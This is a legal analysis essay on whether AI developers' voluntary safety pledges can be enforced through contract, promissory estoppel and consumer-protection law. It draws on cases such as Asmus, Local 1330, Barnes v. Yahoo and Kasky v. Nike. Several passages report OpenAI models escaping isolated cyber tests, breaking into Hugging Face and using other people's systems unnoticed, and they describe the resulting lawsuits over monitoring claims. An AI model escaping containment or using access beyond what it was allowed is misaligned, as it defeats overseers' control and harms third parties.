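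The dissent seems more persuasive on the facts, but the majority's rule is the law in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Oddly, a company may be freer under this rule to cancel a policy with a vague end point than one with a precise one. If a developer pledged to hold back a model "until conditions improve", a court would probably treat the pledge as indefinite, and the developer could end it after a reasonable time. If it pledged to hold back the model until a named laboratory reported that the model had passed a named test, it might have to keep the pledge until then.

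Most American courts that had considered the question by 2000 took a view similar to California's. Arizona's supreme court was an exception, holding in 1999 that an employer needs its employees' agreement to such a change and must give them something new in return. The court feared that an employer could otherwise change the terms and fire someone on the same day.

Anthropic's former commitment to pause makes a useful comparison. Suppose its employees could show that the commitment had become part of their contracts.

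| Requirement in *Asmus* | Pacific Bell's job security policy | Anthropic's commitment to pause |
|---|---|---|
| No definite duration | Had an end condition, but the majority thought nobody could measure it | Had no end date |
| Reasonable time in force | About six years | About two years and five months, with wider exceptions after the first year |
| Reasonable notice | About six months, after an earlier warning | Anthropic's current policy allows it to publish a change on the day it takes effect |
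| No interference with vested benefits | The majority found that job security was not a vested benefit | None is obvious |

A court might accept two and a half years as a reasonable time in a field that changes this quickly. Changes that take effect the day they are announced look harder to defend, because notice gives people time to respond. An employee who had joined Anthropic because of the commitment, for example, might want time to look for another job before the commitment ended.

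However, the employees would struggle to get that far. Chin described the earlier California cases as involving promises of a significant benefit to the employee, such as job security or severance pay, which employees reasonably understood as contractual. A commitment to pause training mainly benefits everyone else, and employees who own shares might lose money from it.

Some other parts of Anthropic's policy look more like terms of employment, such as the right to report violations anonymously and perhaps staff access to the full Risk Reports. The company narrowed that access in July 2026.

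### Who could sue, and for what?

Customers provide consideration by paying for access to a model, but a promise in a separate safety framework is not automatically part of their contract. Many business contracts also include a clause stating that the document is the complete agreement, which makes it hard to add a promise from the company's website.

The position changes if the contract itself requires the developer to follow its safety framework "as published on the date of this agreement". The customer's fee then pays for that promise too, and the fixed date prevents the developer from weakening the promise by amending the framework. If the clause refers instead to the framework "as updated from time to time", the customer must again argue about notice and good faith.

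A customer who proved a breach might be able to cancel the contract, recover part of the fee or claim the cost of switching to another supplier, although commercial contracts often cap such claims. A hospital could therefore get its money back for a model the developer had not properly tested, but it would be much less likely to persuade a judge to stop the developer from training the next one.

Governments could use their purchasing power in the same way. An agency could make testing, outside audits or incident reports a condition of buying a model, and could withhold payment or end the contract if the company did not comply. Procurement was presumably among the unnamed levers Jeff Zients had in mind in 2023. A contractor that knowingly made false claims about its compliance to get paid could also face triple damages under the federal False Claims Act. But procurement gives the government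 little leverage over a developer that does not want government contracts.

Anyone outside the contract would have to sue as a third-party beneficiary, and would have to show more than that they would have been better off if the developer had kept its promise. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court required claimants to show that benefiting them was a motivating purpose of the contract, and that letting them sue would fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. The claimant, a worker who alleged that her employer's payroll company had miscalculated her wages, lost because the court concluded that the employer had hired the company for its own benefit.

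Claims under government contracts are often harder still, because nearly all such contracts are meant to benefit the public in some way. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), several firms had accepted federal money and promised to train and employ disadvantaged residents of East Los Angeles. The firms did not provide the jobs, but the same court refused to let the residents sue. One reason was that the contracts provided for refunds to the government, which suggested the parties had not meant the firms to be liable to the residents as well.

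Suppose OpenAI had promised a federal agency, in a paid contract, to keep its cyber tests isolated, and its models had then broken into Hugging Face as they did in July 2026. Hugging Face could try to sue for negligence, which does not depend on a promise. To enforce the contract, it would have to show that OpenAI and the agency meant to protect companies like Hugging Face and to let them sue. One sentence in the contract could establish both, but OpenAI would have little reason to agree to it unless the agency insisted.

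## Can someone who relied on a pledge enforce it?

Under promissory estoppel, someone who has no contract with a developer may still be able to enforce a safety pledge if they relied on it and lost something as a result. Their reliance takes the place of consideration, the exchange that most pledges lack. In the cases closest to AI pledges, claimants did better when someone had made them a specific promise directly than when they had relied on a company's public statements.

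### What a claimant has to prove

Without such a rule, contract law can be harsh. Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, a set of teaching materials, reprints *Kirksey v. Kirksey*, an Alabama case from the 1840s. A man wrote to his brother's widow that if she came to see him, he would give her a place to raise her family. She left her home and moved about sixty miles with her children. About two years later, he made her leave. The court rejected her claim because it saw the promise as a gift.

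Courts were often more willing to enforce pledges to charities. If fifty parishioners each pledged money for a meeting house and the church began building, judges tended to make the donors pay. These pledges were gifts too, so the judges had to stretch the idea of consideration to enforce them. Section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts now states a separate rule for such cases. A promise is binding if the speaker should reasonably expect it to lead someone to act or refrain from acting, it does lead them to do so, and "injustice can be avoided only by enforcement of the promise".

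Courts require a clear promise, not just a prediction or a hope. The speaker's conduct can help show that a promise was made. In *Harvey v. Dow*, a 2008 case from Maine, parents had talked for years about leaving land to their children. Their daughter built a house on it for about $200,000, with her father's consent and substantial help, but her parents then refused to give her a deed. The trial judge thought their promises were too indefinite to enforce. Maine's highest court set the judgment aside, noting that the judge had considered the parents' general statements but not their actions. By similar reasoning, a developer that had already held back two models under its safety policy would find it harder to argue that the policy was only an aspiration.

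The claimant must also have actually relied on the promise, and that reliance must have been reasonable and foreseeable to the speaker. Under the official comments on section 90, courts should consider how definite and substantial the reliance was relative to the remedy the claimant wants, and how formally the speaker made the promise.

Even when a claimant succeeds, a court can limit the remedy to what the claimant lost by relying on the promise, which may be less than the promise was worth. In one of the Restatement's examples, a distributor mistakenly tells a man that a radio manufacturer has accepted him as a dealer. He spends $1,150 getting ready but receives no radios. He can recover the $1,150, but not the profit he would have made on his first 30 radios. In a variant, the distributor misleads him deliberately, with the manufacturer's approval, and makes him buy a former dealer's assets.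 He can then recover the lost profit as well as his expenses.

### Companies that talked about keeping factories open

In 1977, rumours spread that U.S. Steel would close its two old mills in Youngstown, Ohio. The local superintendent told workers over the company's telephone hotline that the company had no immediate plans to do so, but that "continued operation of these plants is absolutely dependent upon their being profit-makers". Managers repeated the message over the next two years. In April 1978 a spokesman told the press that the company had always said the mills would stay open if they became profitable, and that they now were.

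The workers took this seriously. Their union branches let the company merge jobs and accepted an unpopular shift pattern that reduced its energy costs. After hearing the company's chairman say on television that the mills were making money, Michael Meser sent his son to a college that charged $2,000 a year instead of one the son could have attended free. Frank Georges bought a house on 27 November 1979 and, while driving home from the bank, heard on the car radio that the mills would close.

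Lynd, one of the workers' lawyers, recalled in *Remembering Local 1330* (2015) that they made promissory estoppel their central claim. The trial judge rejected it because nobody had definitely promised to keep the mills open, the statements came from employees and public relations staff rather than company officers, and the mills had never become profitable. The second reason is a little odd, since the chairman had made one of the statements himself. In the television remarks that Meser heard, he also said that the company had "no plans" to close the mills, and that only huge environmental costs or unproductive operation would lead to a shutdown.

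The appeal depended on the meaning of "profitable". The workers subtracted only variable costs from revenue, and by that measure the mills made about $32.6 million in 1979. U.S. Steel also subtracted depreciation, administration, selling costs and taxes. For 1980 it forecast a similar margin by the workers' measure but an overall loss of $9.4 million. Local managers had used the workers' measure when they set targets and announced success. Edwards nevertheless held, in *Local 1330, United Steel Workers of America v. United States Steel Corporation* (1980), that nobody could reasonably have expected the company to keep the mills open on the basis of that measure.

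A court could likewise accept a developer's definition in a dispute over whether a model had reached a capability threshold. The trial judge accepted U.S. Steel's definition because it was reasonable and nobody had shown bad faith. But he said he might have had to choose between the definitions if the word had appeared in a written contract. AI developers put their thresholds in writing, so a court might examine the wording more closely than he examined a series of hotline messages.

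General Motors made weaker statements than U.S. Steel had. In 1988 it asked Ypsilanti Township in Michigan for a twelve-year tax reduction on a $75 million project to build a new car at its Willow Run plant. The plant manager told a public hearing that, with "favorable market demand", the project would allow the plant to "continue production and maintain continuous employment for our employees". The township agreed, but three years later the company announced that it was moving the work to Texas. A trial judge found that General Motors had made a promise and ordered it to keep producing those cars at Willow Run.

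The Michigan Court of Appeals, in *Ypsilanti Township v. General Motors Corp* (1993), reversed. The judges thought the manager had only expressed a hope, in the exaggerated language that companies use when they want a tax break. They also thought relying on his statement would have been unreasonable, because people at the hearing understood that the company was not committing itself. The chairman of the county board complained there that the plant "has not given us any commitments", and nobody on the township board disagreed.

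The evidence from the hearing weakens the case for enforcing an AI pledge. Officials, journalists and campaigners have often said that these pledges are voluntary and contain no penalties for companies that break them. A developer could quote such remarks as evidence that informed people knew not to rely on its pledge.

### Promises to one person

Cecilia Barnes received a more specific assurance. In late 2004 her former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her on Yahoo with nude photographs and her work contact details, and men she did not know began calling and visiting her office. Yahoo ignored her written requests for months. The day before a local news programme was due to cover the story, Yahoo's director of communications phoned Barnes and said she would "personally walk the statements over" to the right department, which would "take care of it". Barnes took no further action for about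 two months, then sued when nothing happened.

A federal statute protects websites from liability for what their users post. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc* (2009), a federal appeals court held that the statute barred Barnes's negligence claim but not a claim based on Yahoo's promise. The court did not decide whether she would win, but the requirements it described for such a claim are discouraging for people who rely on published policies. The promise must be clear enough to serve as a contract offer. A "general monitoring policy" is not enough, and a company that wants to avoid liability "need only disclaim any intention to be bound".

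Dan Cohen got further than Barnes and won damages. During Minnesota's 1982 election campaign, he gave reporters from two newspapers court records about a candidate's old shoplifting conviction. The reporters promised to keep Cohen's name secret, but their editors overruled them and printed it. His employer fired him the same day.

Minnesota's supreme court at first rejected Cohen's claim, partly because neither side had thought they were making a legally binding contract. After the US Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment did not prevent a claim of promissory estoppel, the Minnesota court upheld a $200,000 award on that basis in *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co* (1992). The promise was unambiguous, and Cohen had handed over the records because of it.

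That left the question of injustice, which Simonett treated as one for judges rather than a jury. He gave a lot of weight to what the newspapers' own staff said. The reporters testified that the editors should have honoured the promises, and the editors conceded that they had never broken one before or since. Similar evidence might exist inside an AI company, for example if its safety staff had always treated a threshold as binding.

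Cohen's case also suggests that calling a pledge "morally binding", as Trump did with the Accord, would not necessarily defeat a claim. The Minnesota court had thought the newspapers' commitment might be only a moral one, but still made them pay. O'Scannlain's approach is less generous to claimants, because a court applying it looks for words consistent with an intention to be legally bound.

The steelworkers and the township had relied on statements about what would probably happen, which depended partly on the markets for steel and cars. Barnes and Cohen had each been promised something specific that was within the organisation's control. A pledge not to release a dangerous model has something in common with both. The developer decides whether to release the model, just as the newspapers decided whether to print Cohen's name. But the developer makes the pledge to everyone at once, so it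 is harder for any one person to show that the developer should have expected them to act on it.

### One broken promise and four claimants

Suppose a developer's published policy reads, "We will not deploy a Level 4 model until an outside laboratory has confirmed that our Level 4 safeguards work." The policy defines Level 4 and lists the safeguards. The developer later announces that its new model has reached Level 4 and releases it without a laboratory's confirmation and without changing the policy. Four claimants sue the developer.

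| Claimant | What the claimant did | Loss claimed |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital | Chose this developer over a cheaper one because of the policy | $400,000 in extra fees and $150,000 in installation costs |
| An engineer | Turned down a better-paid job and moved across the country to join the developer | $60,000 a year in pay and $15,000 in moving costs |
| A rival developer | Held back its own Level 4 model for three months | $30 million in profits |
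| A pharmacist | Nothing, since she had never heard of the policy; criminals used the new model to attack her shop's computers | $200,000 in repairs and lost business |

The promise is probably clear enough for all four. It names one act and one condition and leaves nothing to the developer's judgment. Most real policies are less definite. The developer could argue that a document addressed to the whole world is only a general policy, of the kind O'Scannlain had in mind. But this promise rules out a particular act, which a policy on monitoring a website usually does not do.

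The developer should have expected customers and recruits to act on the policy, since winning their trust is one of the main reasons to publish it. It should probably have expected the same of rivals, since developers read one another's policies. Anthropic's current policy, for example, has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

The pharmacist's claim fails because she did not rely on the pledge. Section 90 protects a "third person" as well as the person who received the promise, but only if the promise led that person to act. The others would need records from the time showing that they relied on the pledge, such as the hospital's purchasing memo or an email in which the engineer explained her choice. The rival's claim is even harder to prove if its own policy required it to wait until its safeguards were ready, because it would then have waited without the pledge.

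A court would expect more caution from the hospital and the rival than from the engineer, because they have lawyers. The hospital could have asked for the promise in its contract, and if the contract says it is the complete agreement, the hospital's claim may well fail. The rival could have asked for a written undertaking, though antitrust law might have made one risky.

The engineer's position would improve if a recruiter had repeated the promise to her, as Yahoo's director did to Barnes. The developer might reply that a recruiter cannot bind the company, which was roughly the objection in Youngstown. But the recruiter would only have been repeating the company's published policy.

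These claimants could mostly recover only small sums. The hospital might get back its installation costs if it had to replace the system, and perhaps some of the extra fees. The engineer could probably recover her moving costs. In another of the Restatement's examples, a baker moves to a new town and sells his business because a supermarket chain has assured him of a franchise, which he never receives. He recovers his moving and living expenses and his losses on the sale. The engineer's claim for lost pay is more doubtful, since the developer has paid her the agreed salary.

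The baker's case is less helpful to the rival. On the chain's advice he also sold a small grocery and missed the profits of the summer tourist season, but under the Restatement he cannot recover those profits. The rival would also have gone three months without sales even if the developer had kept its promise, and the comments on section 90 state that damages should not normally leave a claimant better off than performance would have. The rival's loss from the breach was the customers who went to the developer in the meantime, and their number would be hard to prove.

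These estimates assume that the court limits damages to losses from reliance. As O'Scannlain noted, some courts award the full value of the promise. The hospital might then recover the cost of a supplier with the safeguards it expected.

A court could in principle order the developer to withdraw the model. The Restatement gives the example of a man who buys a house after his neighbour promises not to build where it would spoil the view, and a court can enforce that promise. But the reliance has to be substantial in relation to the remedy. A judge would probably not order the withdrawal of a model that millions of people use because a hospital had lost a few hundred thousand dollars.

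The pharmacist would do better to sue for negligence, which does not generally require reliance. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already matter in such cases, because American courts ask what precautions were reasonable, not merely what was common. The developer's policy might then be evidence of what a careful company would have done, though the pharmacist would still have to show that the missing safeguards would have prevented the attack. She might also sue under consumer law, since a claim of deception may not require proof that each person relied on the pledge.

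### Is it reasonable to rely on a policy that can change?

Developers publish safety policies partly to gain people's trust, which makes it awkward for them to argue later that no one should have trusted them. The wording of the policies often encourages trust too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are insufficient. The Seoul pledge contains a similar condition.

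These documents are also formal, which helps a claimant. Williams and Freund observed that Anthropic did not correct the common belief that its commitment to pause was binding. A company that knows people are relying on its words and lets them continue will struggle to argue that their reliance was unforeseeable.

However, the documents themselves warn that they may change. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* quoted the Seoul text's caveat that the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future". Anthropic's policy includes a log of its revisions since 2023. Anyone who takes a job because of such a policy therefore has reason to know that the company can rewrite it.

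Close readers disagree about what the older commitments meant. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader quoted the words "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development" from an earlier explanation of such commitments. The reader thought it would be strange if this had meant delaying only when other companies did too, but conceded that the text was not explicit about a unilateral pause. The explanation also discussed escape clauses. A court might well conclude that a promise to pause unilaterally was not clear enough to enforce.

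The warning that a policy may be revised is a good defense against someone who relied on the policy staying in place. It is much weaker against someone who relied on the developer following the current text, because the Pacific Bell case showed that the right to change a policy doesn't allow a developer to ignore it while it is in force.

In the example, the developer released the model without amending its policy. The revision clause would therefore be a poor defence against the rival, which waited only three months and could check the policy throughout, although the rival's claim has other problems. The clause would be a better defence against the engineer, whose decision to move depended on the policy lasting for years.

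If the developer had amended the policy an hour before the release, all three reliance claims would be considerably weaker. The claimants could argue that an hour was not fair notice, but it is hard to say that they reasonably expected more under a policy that allows changes to take effect immediately. On O'Scannlain's view, a sentence stating that the policy creates no legal obligations would probably protect the developer even better. But customers and recruits could read that sentence too, and some might trust the policy less because of it.

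## Can a broken pledge count as deceiving consumers?

A developer that breaks a safety pledge may have deceived consumers under US law, even if it had no contract with them and none can prove they relied on the pledge. Consumer law is probably the best general legal tool for pledges that describe what a developer already does. It is less useful for promises to stop at some later point.

The main federal provision is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and private citizens cannot sue under it. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, many of which also allow private lawsuits.

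### The FTC's test for deception

The FTC set out its approach in a policy statement in 1983. It looks for three things:

- a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers
- a reading of it that is reasonable for a consumer in the circumstances
- materiality, which means that the claim or omission is likely to affect consumers' decisions about a product or service

Most of the requirements that defeat a contract claim do not apply to a deception claim. Consumers do not need to have given the company anything in exchange for its pledge, because the law is meant to keep market information accurate, not to enforce bargains. The FTC also does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that the pledge misled a particular person.

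Ambiguity is also riskier for a company in a deception case than in a contract case. Under the 1983 statement, if a claim has two reasonable meanings, the company can be liable if either is false. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it called its clause on misalignment safeguards "ambiguous". A judge in a contract case would have to choose between OpenAI's reading and its critics', but in a deception case the FTC could succeed on the critics' reading if reasonable readers would have shared it, the claim was material and OpenAI had not done what those readers expected.

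It is less clear who those readers are. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Few ordinary ChatGPT users have studied the tables in the Preparedness Framework, but a bank's security team might have before choosing a model. A deception case about a framework's finer details would therefore probably be stronger if it treated business customers as the audience.

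### "We monitor every test" and "we will pause"

Suppose a developer writes on its website, "We monitor every test of our models", but its staff monitor only four tests in five. The statement is false, and a reasonable reader would take "every" literally. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, although a company can try to show that its customers did not care. Whoever wrote the page may have honestly believed the claim, but that would not help the developer. The FTC expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them.

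"We will pause if a model becomes too dangerous" is harder to call false, because nothing has happened yet that could contradict it. But it implies that the company now intends to pause, and perhaps that it has some way of deciding when. If its executives had privately agreed never to pause while competitors continued, the pledge was misleading from the start. If they meant it at first, it became misleading when they changed their minds, provided they left it on the website.

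If a company no longer intends to pause, the easiest way for it to avoid deceiving anyone is to delete its pledge, which is awkward for people who want developers to keep their pledges. Anthropic's rewrite of its pause commitment in February 2026 disappointed many readers, but under consumer law it was much safer than leaving the old text in place and ignoring it.

Real statements vary in how much they assert about the present.

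| Statement | What a reader would take from it | What would make it deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, September 2026: "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model" | A fact about what OpenAI is doing | OpenAI had not held back any training |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025: it will "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards | An intention, and probably some procedure for carrying it out | Executives never meant to halt, or decided not to and left the text in place |
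| The Accord's signatories, December 2026: each will "hire an external auditor" by 31 December | An intention with a deadline | A company had no plan to hire one when it agreed; missing the date is weaker evidence |
| White House pledge, 2023: companies have a "duty to make sure their products are safe" | Very little that anyone could check | Probably nothing, unless a company paired it with a more specific claim |

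### Puffery, and whether the claim matters

The White House phrase about safe products could count as puffery, which is praise or assurance too general for a reasonable person to rely on. Federal courts in California usually ask whether someone could measure or test the claim. "The best coffee in town" is puffery because no one can test it, unlike "roasted within the last week". Words such as "robust" and "responsible", which are common in safety policies, are closer to puffery when they stand alone.

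But context can turn a slogan into a factual claim. Taxi companies sued Uber over advertising with the phrase "safest rides on the road". Uber argued that this was puffery, but in 2015 Judge Jon Tigar let much of the case continue. Uber had surrounded the slogan with details of its background checks, and a reasonable customer could have concluded that its rides were measurably safer than taxi rides. Prosecutors in San Francisco and Los Angeles brought a separate case over Uber's claims, including those about background checks. Uber settled in 2016 for $10 million and agreed to pay up to $15 million more if it did not comply with the settlement.

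The claim "we develop AI responsibly" is probably puffery on its own, but it may not be if the next sentence describes outside testing that never took place.

Materiality is perhaps a bigger problem for AI pledges than puffery. An Uber passenger cares whether the driver has a criminal record, but someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework may not care how well the developer isolates its experimental models. The people most at risk from a badly run test are often not customers. The FTC's presumption that safety claims are material helps, but a developer could argue that it covers only the safety of the product, not that of the company's research.

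### Nike's statements about its factories

In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court considered a similar gap between a product and how a company makes it. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of tolerating abuse and illegally low pay in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents, and athletic directors. Among other things, it said the workers were paid at least the legal wage and protected from physical and sexual abuse. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), alleging that many of these statements were false.

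Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, where the First Amendment protects even some false statements. The court ruled against Nike by four votes to three, in an opinion by Justice Joyce Kennard, holding that the statements were commercial speech, which the First Amendment does not protect if it is false or misleading. Kennard considered who was speaking, to whom, and about what. Nike sold shoes, its audience included potential buyers, and it was describing its own business to maintain sales. It didn't matter that the statements were not in advertisements, or that the shoes were the same whether or not the statements were true.

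A developer's safety framework fits this description fairly well. The developer sells access to its models, potential customers are part of the audience, and the framework describes the developer's own operations. An executive's essay on whether AI will cause mass unemployment is much further from commercial speech. A speech to legislators that mixes policy arguments with claims about the company's own testing would be harder to classify.

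Justice Ming Chin, who had written the majority opinion in the Pacific Bell case, was among the dissenters. He objected that Nike's critics could speak freely while Nike risked a lawsuit over every factual mistake in its reply. Nike did cite the case when it decided not to publish its next corporate responsibility report. An AI developer might also publish less about its safety work.

Nobody established whether Nike's statements were true. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the First Amendment question. Nike then settled for $1.5 million, which went to a labour monitoring group. The California Supreme Court's ruling remains important in that state, but courts elsewhere do not have to follow it.

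Kasky did not claim that Nike had harmed him personally. California voters ended private suits of this kind in 2004. Private parties now have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, although the attorney general does not.

### What the FTC did with privacy promises

The FTC's privacy cases are the closest precedent for enforcing voluntary safety policies. No general federal law required websites to have a privacy policy when the FTC began bringing these cases in the late 1990s, and none does now. Companies published policies anyway to reassure their customers, and the FTC treated breaking one as deception.

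The FTC has also treated a change of policy as unlawful in some circumstances. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, promised customers it would not share their personal information. It then rented the information to marketers, and later revised its policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC alleged that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information collected under the old one. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

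The precedent has limited relevance to AI policies, because a developer usually weakens its policy for future models, which does not affect what customers have already handed over. It would be more useful to a customer who had paid for a year's access relying on a safety promise that the developer withdrew after a month.

In a much larger case, the FTC accused Facebook in 2011 of breaking several privacy promises. Facebook had allegedly told users that it would not share their personal information with advertisers, and then shared it. It had also said that it certified the security of apps in a "Verified Apps" programme, but the FTC alleged that it did not. A developer that said it had tested a model when it had not would be making much the same kind of false statement.

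Facebook settled without paying a fine or admitting the allegations, and accepted an order that became final in 2012 and was to last 20 years. The order prohibited it from misrepresenting how it protected users' information. It also required Facebook to run a privacy programme, obtain users' consent before overriding their privacy settings, and hire outside assessors every two years.

An order like this makes the next breach much costlier. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first act of deception under section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the agency to recover consumers' money in such cases. But once a company is under an order, each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088 (the 2025 maximum), and each day of a continuing failure to obey can count as a separate violation.

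In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated the order, partly by letting apps collect data about users' friends even though its privacy settings suggested that users could prevent this. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year. It also accepted a stricter order that required Mark Zuckerberg to personally certify the company's compliance. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it was too lenient.

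Facebook's penalty depended on how many violations it might have committed. At the 2025 rate, the penalty for a year-long breach would be about $19 million if a court counted only the days, and billions if it counted affected users. Because Facebook settled, no court had to choose between the two methods.

A similar order against an AI developer could prohibit it from misrepresenting its tests and require outside assessments of its safety programme. This would turn part of a voluntary policy into a legal duty, with heavy penalties for violations. But enforcement may be too slow to keep up with new models. Almost eight years passed between the FTC's first complaint against Facebook and the fine, and frontier developers now replace their best models several times a year.

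### Could the FTC have enforced the White House pledges?

The White House's press release of 21 July 2023 and the news articles that followed it stressed that the seven companies' commitments were voluntary. The law firm Kelley Drye's post *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"* argued that the FTC could nevertheless enforce the pledges as they stood. Senior officials from all seven had affirmed them in public, and some of the companies had repeated or expanded on them on their websites. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes, such as the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States.

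Kelley Drye accepted that many of the pledges were vague or about the future, but thought that some were enforceable immediately, including those on testing models and reporting their limitations. It also pointed out that the FTC considers the "net impression" a statement conveys to an ordinary consumer, "not to a contracts lawyer". Qualifications deep in a document may therefore not correct a misleading headline.

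The argument seems right about the FTC's powers, at least for the pledge on testing. A company that falsely told customers it had red-teamed its models would be in trouble even if it had never made a pledge at the White House. Proving a false claim would be harder. The low scores that Wang and colleagues gave many companies reflect missing disclosures rather than false statements, so the FTC would have needed to demand internal records. And as Kelley Drye conceded, most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have tested its theory less often than the number of cases suggests.

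Kelley Drye also predicted that the FTC "probably will" find ways to enforce the pledges. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over them or over any developer's safety framework.

The FTC's current interest in AI is mostly in issues other than broken pledges. It still pursues false claims about what AI products can do. In 2025, for example, it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was only 53% accurate when tested on general content. But that December the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

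In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy", and it took comments until 31 July. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC's premise is that AI companies have told users, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to do what users ask. A company that secretly trains a model to pursue some other aim, such as an ideological one, may therefore be deceiving users. Ordinary errors caused by the technology's limits would not be deceptive, but misstating how often they happen could be.

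The proposal's reasoning could apply to safety pledges, though it doesn't address them. If the FTC can infer a promise of accuracy from how companies generally present their products, it should have less difficulty with an express promise to test for dangerous abilities. The proposal could also make some safeguards riskier for developers. Arnold & Porter expects companies to struggle to reconcile it with state laws and their own responsible-AI commitments. A filter that quietly gives a worse answer to a question about viruses might count as undisclosed steering, while one that openly refuses to answer probably would not. A disclosure "buried in terms of service" may not be enough.

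### Eight states against OpenAI

States have been more willing than the FTC to sue over safety claims. Florida was the first, suing OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 and alleging that they had released a product that encouraged self-harm and violence "while falsely assuring users it was safe", as Fortune (2026) reported.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts under their consumer protection laws. Most of the allegations concern ChatGPT's effects on its users, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. According to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety for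 profit. They add that the danger rogue agents posed to the public was foreseeable.

"Adequate" is a matter of judgment, so OpenAI may well argue that any such assurance was opinion or puffery. The states would have a stronger case if they could identify a specific test that OpenAI claimed to have run but had not. As reported, their claims rest much more on OpenAI's general assurances and the product's design than on the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. But the link to consumers is stronger than in most disputes over safety frameworks, because the people the states say OpenAI misled are often the people they say ChatGPT harmed.

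The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company wanted policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company" (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The suits were still pending in mid-November.

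### Campaigners against five developers

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under the UCL. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI.

The UCL forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a claimant needs to show only one of the three. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, so claimants can base a UCL claim on that violation.

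In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the nonprofits begin with executives' warnings about AI and argue that the warnings are true, so their case barely resembles a claim about broken pledges. They quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and cite Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

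The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement (using AI to build more capable AI) and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models and are not asking for money.

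A safety policy could be evidence in such a case that a company knew about a danger, but the theory does not depend on proving the policy false. A developer that plays down the risks may face a deception claim, but describing them frankly gives these plaintiffs their most useful quotations. Frankness still seems legally safer, because the nonprofits have to persuade a judge that developing the technology is itself unlawful.

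The nonprofits also have to show that they lost money or property. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it held that staff time a medical association had diverted to counter an insurer's policy could count as such a loss. The nonprofits may be able to make a similar argument about their work on AI. On 13 November, Bot Mutiny reported that no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

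### California against OpenAI

The suit that California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November comes closest to treating broken safety assurances as deception. Bonta is suing the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and public nuisance law.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models "under strict control and with constant oversight", and that it had robust monitoring and test environments strong enough to contain the models. The state says these statements were misleading because, in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were using other people's systems.

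These are mostly claims about the present, like "we monitor every test", which makes them easier to prove false than a promise to pause. "Constant oversight" is also fairly specific. If OpenAI's logs show long periods without human or automated monitoring, the company will struggle to defend the phrase. It may argue that automated monitoring counts as oversight, or that the full context of its statements made their limits clear.

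The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. That could support the claim that its public assurances were misleading, but a company can break an internal rule without deceiving people who never knew about it. The complaint's opening pages focus on monitoring and containment, not on whether a model had reached "Critical" or whether OpenAI had a duty to the public to halt. This is sensible because it avoids the disputes over wording that have made those questions hard to settle.

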